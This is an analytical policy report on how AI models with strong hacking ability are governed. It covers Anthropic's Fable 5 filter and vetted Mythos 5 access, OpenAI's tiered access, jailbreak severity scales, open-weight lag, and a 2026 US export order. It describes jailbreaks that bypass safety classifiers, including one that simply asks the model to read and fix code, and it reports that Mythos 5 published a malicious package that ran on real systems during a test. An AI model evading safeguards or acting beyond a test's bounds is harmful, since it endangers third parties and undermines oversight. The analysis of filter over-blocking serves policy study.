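One clear advantage of the American arrangement is that officials can see a model before the public does. A European recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

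The European computing threshold helps developers predict whether the law will cover a model, but not what level of hacking ability would lead to a restriction. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk if its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act does not specify a test score that would meet that standard.

Developers partly fill this gap themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI summarises its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the framework containing its High and Critical thresholds. When the Commission examines an OpenAI model for cyber-offence, it may therefore start from a threshold that OpenAI wrote.

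## Can a restriction leave the rest of the model in use?

A regulator that finds a model too good at hacking can demand that the developer withdraw it, but then everyone who used it for other work loses it too. Since developers cannot yet cleanly remove the ability in training, the main alternatives are to filter requests to the finished model and to vet its users. In June 2026 Anthropic did both with one set of weights, which it released to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that block hacking, and to a small number of vetted organisations as Mythos 5, without those safeguards.

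### Fable 5's filter

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
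| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware, investigating an attack | Allow |

The second category is everyday work for security professionals, but the text of a request rarely shows whether the user has the system owner's permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category until it has a better way to identify trustworthy users.

The blocked requests in the third category form what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Anthropic knows that most of them are harmless, but it blocks them because a classifier that stopped only clearly dangerous requests would let some dangerous ones through when it made small errors. The margin also weakens jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless tasks. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

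When the filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic found that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The filter therefore keeps the public's access to hacking help at about the level of a model that was already on sale.

Fable 5's restrictions noticeably affected legitimate users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in an index of economically useful work. Not all of these cases were about hacking, because Fable 5 has similar filters for biology, chemistry and some AI research. Customers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had set up the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves, and a refusal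 can stop an automated job halfway. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security specialist describes losing access to Fable 5 partway through his research when he asked it about jailbreaks.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a very accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one.

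The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Here h is 0.0001, c is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives just under 1%. A company therefore can't treat one blocked request as a sign of criminal intent, because it would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

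Widening a filter's safety margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more and more harmless ones. The second row of this table shows a filter with a wider margin, and the third shows a better-trained filter that makes fewer mistakes.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 101 |
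| Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 999 | 499,950 | 500 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 10 |

The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 399,960 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worthwhile if one harmful request could shut down a hospital and blocked users still got an answer from a slightly older model. It would not be worthwhile if the nine requests came from people who could get the same help elsewhere.

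The average also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. If security staff send 100,000 of the 10 million requests, and 60,000 of the first filter's 99,990 mistakes affect them, they lose 60% of their requests, while everyone else loses about 0.4%. A translator might never notice the filter, but a security analyst might find the model useless, and a weaker substitute helps least with hard security problems.

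An account's history gives the company more information than a single request does. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests a month would seldom have more than a few blocked, so an account with 50 blocked requests stands out. But a penetration tester's account might look just like a criminal's, so the company has to find out who holds each account to tell them apart.

### Vetting the users

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scheme for sharing its strongest hacking models with organisations that maintain important software. It began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated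 that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme admits individuals as well as organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, vetted defenders get the same model with looser safeguards, and a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

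OpenAI illustrates the levels with a vulnerability that was already public. When a user asked for an exploit to check whether a repair had worked, the standard version refused and the version for vetted defenders wrote one. When the user then asked to try it on a live website, the vetted version offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on a local copy. GPT-5.5-Cyber's published answer includes no request for proof that the user owned the website. Protection at this level comes mainly from vetting users, agreeing what they may do and monitoring them.

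| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Verified individuals and teams doing defensive work | A limited group protecting critical infrastructure |
| Who chooses | Anthropic, which now coordinates with the US government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What members get | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for example when analysing malware or checking repairs | Help with penetration testing and other authorised attacks |

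OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so the model isn't meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. People OpenAI turns down for GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use GPT-5.5 for programming, writing or research. In April and May 2026, organisations outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview even for work unrelated to security. Fable 5 largely removed that disadvantage by giving the public a model of similar general ability with hacking blocked.

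The US government also influences who gets access. On 26 June, after its order against Anthropic's two models earlier that month, it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said it was still working with officials to restore access for the others.

### How many defenders should have access?

Glasswing's early results support wide access. By the start of June, partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have equally strong models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders who have to wait for access may therefore get such a model no sooner than attackers do.

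Open-source maintainers have a particularly good claim to access, because companies and governments build on code that they may maintain with little funding. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warns that AI could add many newly discovered flaws to their existing work. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

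The reply is that each new member might misuse the model or lose control of an account. If this happened to one member in 2,000 each year, a scheme with 200 members would have one incident every ten years, and a scheme with 200,000 would have 100 a year. In early June, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards good enough to allow everyone access to Mythos-level hacking ability and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Fable 5, released a week later, has a filter that withholds that ability, so its release was consistent with Anthropic's statement.

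Wider access may also produce more reports than anyone can deal with. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. This is a good reason to admit people who can repair software before people who only look for flaws in it. Admitting them first also makes a small scheme more useful than its size suggests, because a company that repairs a widely used database protects every customer who installs the update. But such a scheme doesn't help a hospital whose own staff wrote its booking system, or a town council that has set up its network badly.

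These arguments support helping far more people to find and repair flaws in their own code than to attack live systems. OpenAI's levels fit that division better than a single list of approved organisations does. They would fit it better still if the company checked who owned each target as well as who was asking.

### Rating a jailbreak

Jailbreaks can get past filters, and no developer can rule them out. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find a prompt that works, which varies widely in practice.

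The non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,000. A search cannot prove that none exists, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

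Officials therefore need to know how severe a reported jailbreak is. They had no agreed way to judge this when one led to the June order against Fable 5. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess the severity of each and match its response to that severity. At the end of June, Anthropic proposed a severity score, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

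Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and breadth is how many different harmful tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

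Suppose two people post jailbreaks for the same model on a public forum. One jailbreak gets the model to point out a common flaw in a web shop's code. The other gets it to do nearly everything the filter was meant to block, from finding unknown flaws to writing malware.

| Criterion | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners find the same flaw | Very high, because the model helps even experts |
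| Breadth | Very low, because it works for one flaw | Very high, because it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because it works first time | High, because a beginner can use it |
| Discoverability | High, because it is public | High, because it is public |
| Level in Anthropic's draft | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The first jailbreak is easy to use and anyone can find it, but it gets the lowest level because Anthropic's rules end the scoring when the capability gain is zero. These levels match Anthropic's own examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a critical rating for a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and an informational rating for an example found in common tutorials.

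Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that works only once. Such a jailbreak would score nothing for breadth, but it could do great damage if the model's answer revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

Because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. That rating is sensible for one old flaw, but as with any marginal threshold, jailbreaks of several equally dangerous models could each score low because the other models exist.

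Resilient Cyber also objects that the four criteria do not cover what the model is connected to. A jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers is more dangerous than a jailbroken chatbot that answers customers' questions. Security teams had a similar problem with CVSS, and the US government has since stopped using it to set deadlines for repairing flaws. Resilient Cyber's other objection is that the companies that wrote the draft also make the models it would rate. It would prefer an independent standards group such as OWASP, which already has a scoring project for AI vulnerabilities.

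The next version nonetheless came from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework has four very similar criteria, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped to write the second. Capability gain now sets both an upper and a lower limit on the overall rating, so a jailbreak that adds little capability cannot score highly just because it is easy to find. Comments are due by 21 December 2026, according to Kumari's *Explained*, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

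A common score would help a government tell which jailbreaks need an urgent response and which a company can repair in the ordinary way. But capability gain counts most toward the score, and competent testers may disagree about it, particularly if they have tried different rival models or put different amounts of effort into testing them. A government using the score would need its own testers to check the company's answer.

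### When the weights are public

Filters fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filters. Vetting fails too, because the developer could vet the first person to download the model but not the people who get copies from that person. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible. In AISI's tests, safeguards hardly hindered the recent open-weight models.

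Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model or change it without warning.

In July 2026 AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models at hacking. For each open model, it looked for an earlier closed model with about the same results and compared their release dates. The results came from 70 narrow tasks and from simulated networks such as The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company.

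| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did much worse at long attacks. AISI is less confident in the results from simulated networks, because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

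A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of task these models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long.

Open models partly make up for this by being cheap. A long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

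The lag gives defenders a rough deadline. Anthropic previewed Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open model would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Z.ai's decision in August to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 suggests that the deadline was still close enough to matter.

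Once a free model can do what a filtered one refuses to do, the filter mostly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic allows for this by classing flaw-finding as high-risk only if other widely available models would miss the flaw. As open models improve, Anthropic should be able to let Fable 5 answer more of these requests without giving attackers anything new.

A developer that intends to publish its weights could instead use the same period to offer the model only through its own servers, with filters for the public and fuller access for vetted defenders. Software makers could then look for flaws and fix them before anyone could download the model. Z.ai waited two weeks, which may be long enough for a browser company to issue an update but is too short for many hospitals to install one.

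## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had a hacking filter, and Mythos 5, which did not. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for everybody. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened the filter and promised closer cooperation.

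### From the Amazon report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

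David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision (cited in Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by the Atlantic Council).

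The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have spent hours pressing the company without giving it anything in writing.

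The idea of excluding foreigners predated the jailbreak. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* reports that a ban on foreign nationals working on such models came up in early discussions of Executive Order 14409 but never made it into a draft.

### How a rule about foreign nationals affected everyone

The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed the restrictions through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

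Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so widely.

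The order also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa could therefore no longer legally use Fable 5, while a colleague with US citizenship or permanent residence could.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell the two engineers apart. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address. They can also easily disguise their location. Many people use the model through other companies' software, in which case Anthropic deals with the company and may never learn who typed a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that such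 indirect use by foreign employees could also count as an export.

Even a perfect nationality check would have left a large gap. R Street notes that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the models.

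HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic might be able to apply a future order of this kind only to foreigners, but every customer would have to prove who they were.

### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein thought export-control law gave the government a plausible basis for acting, depending on what it was controlling. The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because anyone who has them has the technology. But Fable 5's weights stay on the servers that run it, so controlling them would have affected some employees and almost no customers. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools that the law already restricts. However, Lutnick's letter named the models, not any type of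 answer.

The order depended on treating the use of a model as an export, which conflicted with the department's guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department did not yet have that power.

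Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access arguably gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company could use a model's answers for distillation. But in the similar case of ordinary software, the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument is therefore hard to sustain under the existing rules, though it might be a good reason for Congress to change them.

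Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether using a model is an export.

### What the Amazon researchers showed

The public knows Amazon's report only from people who have read it or heard about it, and their descriptions differ sharply. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known.

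On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon, Anthropic gave a fuller account, reporting that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This was more serious than anything in the first statement and partly supports the officials, because the filter should block exploit-writing.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, using the bypass for these tasks added almost no risk, because attackers could already do them with other models. Kimi K2.7 is also Chinese, so an American export order could not restrict access to it.

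Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she is a security specialist, and her description matches the company's on the main point.

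Anthropic does not discuss one limit of these tests. If the flaws were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, the tests could not show how much the bypass would help with harder ones. A better test would use code with flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find, and check whether the same technique gets Fable 5 to find them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but does not describe a test like this. The evidence shows that the reported results were harmless and makes it likely that the technique was too.

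More than 100 security specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". Their claim is more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 at completing exploits on ExploitBench that spring.

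CAISI's view also counts against the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that their department had judged inadequate. But the public learned of this view from Anthropic, and a filter can be strong overall and still have a gap.

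Anthropic says US officials, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding was not a universal jailbreak either, since it involved one narrow kind of request.

### The Senate testimony about classified systems

On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The timing made the remark seem to explain the shutdown.

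An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder version, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reprinted. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run an exercise through Project Glasswing in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, though this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and nobody has published the results of the exercise.

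Finding a flaw in a classified network is still impressive, and worrying for the people who run it. But the official's account is safer to rely on than Warner's, because it is more cautious and more specific, and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. The model was probably Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been out for only two days.

Some reports treated the exercise and the jailbreak as one event. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* says the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak that let Mythos into the classified systems. But the exercise was authorised, and the Amazon researchers had tested Fable 5, the version with the filter. A member of the public with Fable 5 could not have repeated the exercise unless the filter had failed far worse than it did in Amazon's report.

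### A narrow concern and a broad restriction

Few people doubted that the model underneath Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was very good at hacking. The exercise on classified systems is further evidence of that ability. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The Amazon report was evidence about the safeguards, showing that one kind of request could get past them. Officials did not publicly describe any attack in which someone had used Fable 5.

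Mythos 5 harmed outsiders in an unrelated incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model published a malicious software package during a test it treated as entirely simulated, and that the package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, which lost login details. Anthropic disclosed the incident in late July, after the controls had ended. Nobody jailbroke the model, so neither a better filter nor a check on customers' nationality would have prevented the harm.

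The order fits none of these concerns well. Officials lifted the controls after a repair to Fable 5's filter, which could not have satisfied them if they objected to the underlying ability. But if they objected to a flaw in the filter, they had little reason to include Mythos 5, which did not have that filter.

US officials may have had a separate reason for the restriction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Removing that partner would have addressed the worry without affecting the others.

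People lost access to all of Fable 5 because a filter failed on one kind of security request, including those who used the model to translate documents or analyse sales figures. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls normally restrict a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this control suspended the models without identifying a prohibited use.

Anthropic could probably have taken a narrower step at short notice by sending every request that looked related to security to the weaker Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests there. Programmers would have noticed the change, but most other customers would not. This was no longer enough once the order arrived, because the licence requirement applied to the model however well Anthropic filtered it. Officials can reply that they asked for a repair first. Without a record of those calls, outsiders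 cannot tell whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request or officials insisted on a full withdrawal.

Acting broadly at first can reasonably be defended. On 12 June officials may not have known how far the jailbreak went, and switching a hosted model back on is much easier than undoing a serious attack. This justifies a pause of a few days while testers investigate, but it is a weaker reason to keep Fable 5 offline for 19 days, particularly since Anthropic's defenders could point to other models that found the same flaws.

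Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and an official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models to be national security threats. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the concern about hacking was genuine, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a binding order.

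### The repair and the government's terms

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of more than 100 approved American organisations, including large companies and government agencies. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

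The version without the hacking filter therefore became available again before the version with it. This makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted filters. Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. A persistent attacker would probably still get through eventually, so what the model then reveals matters more than the block rate. Anthropic's tests suggest it would give help that weaker models already provide.

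The figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. It does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can judge whether its benefits justified the extra blocking. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution, so the new classifier may have hindered programmers more than attackers.

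The department lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

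Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises go far beyond fixing one jailbreak. They may well improve safety, but Anthropic made them in private negotiations while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market. Other developers could not learn from the result what would lead to such an order or end it.

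Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed AI of its own.

### GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. The strongest was Sol, followed by the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna. OpenAI had shown the models to the government beforehand. At officials' request, it at first gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government.

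OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the company's best model yet for cybersecurity. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. This result made the security specialists' judgement, "not uniquely good", more accurate than when they wrote it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below its Critical threshold.

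This time officials were concerned about the models' ability, and they did not publicly point to a failure in the safeguards. The restriction was again broader than the concern, because it covered every use of all three models, including Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. Officials may have had some reason to include Terra, since OpenAI also reported that Terra and Luna got much better at writing exploits when they had more time to reason.

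OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with the company's executives. OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

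| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Form | Binding order to obtain an export licence | Request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations | None cited publicly |
| Public reason | A jailbreak, and possible misuse by foreign military intelligence | Strong hacking ability |
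| Who lost access | Foreign nationals under the order, everyone in practice | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| How long | Fable 5 for 19 days; Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, depending on the user | 13 days |
| How it ended | Letters from the Commerce secretary, with conditions | White House clearance |

The request to OpenAI did less immediate damage because customers kept the models they already had, so their software kept working. Executive Order 14409 did not provide formal rules for this request either, because officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework. But after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had a strong incentive to agree.

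An informal request is also harder to challenge in court. Legion could sue over the order to Anthropic because it came in a dated letter that cited two legal provisions. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June would probably have had no government decision to challenge, only OpenAI's choice to delay its own product.
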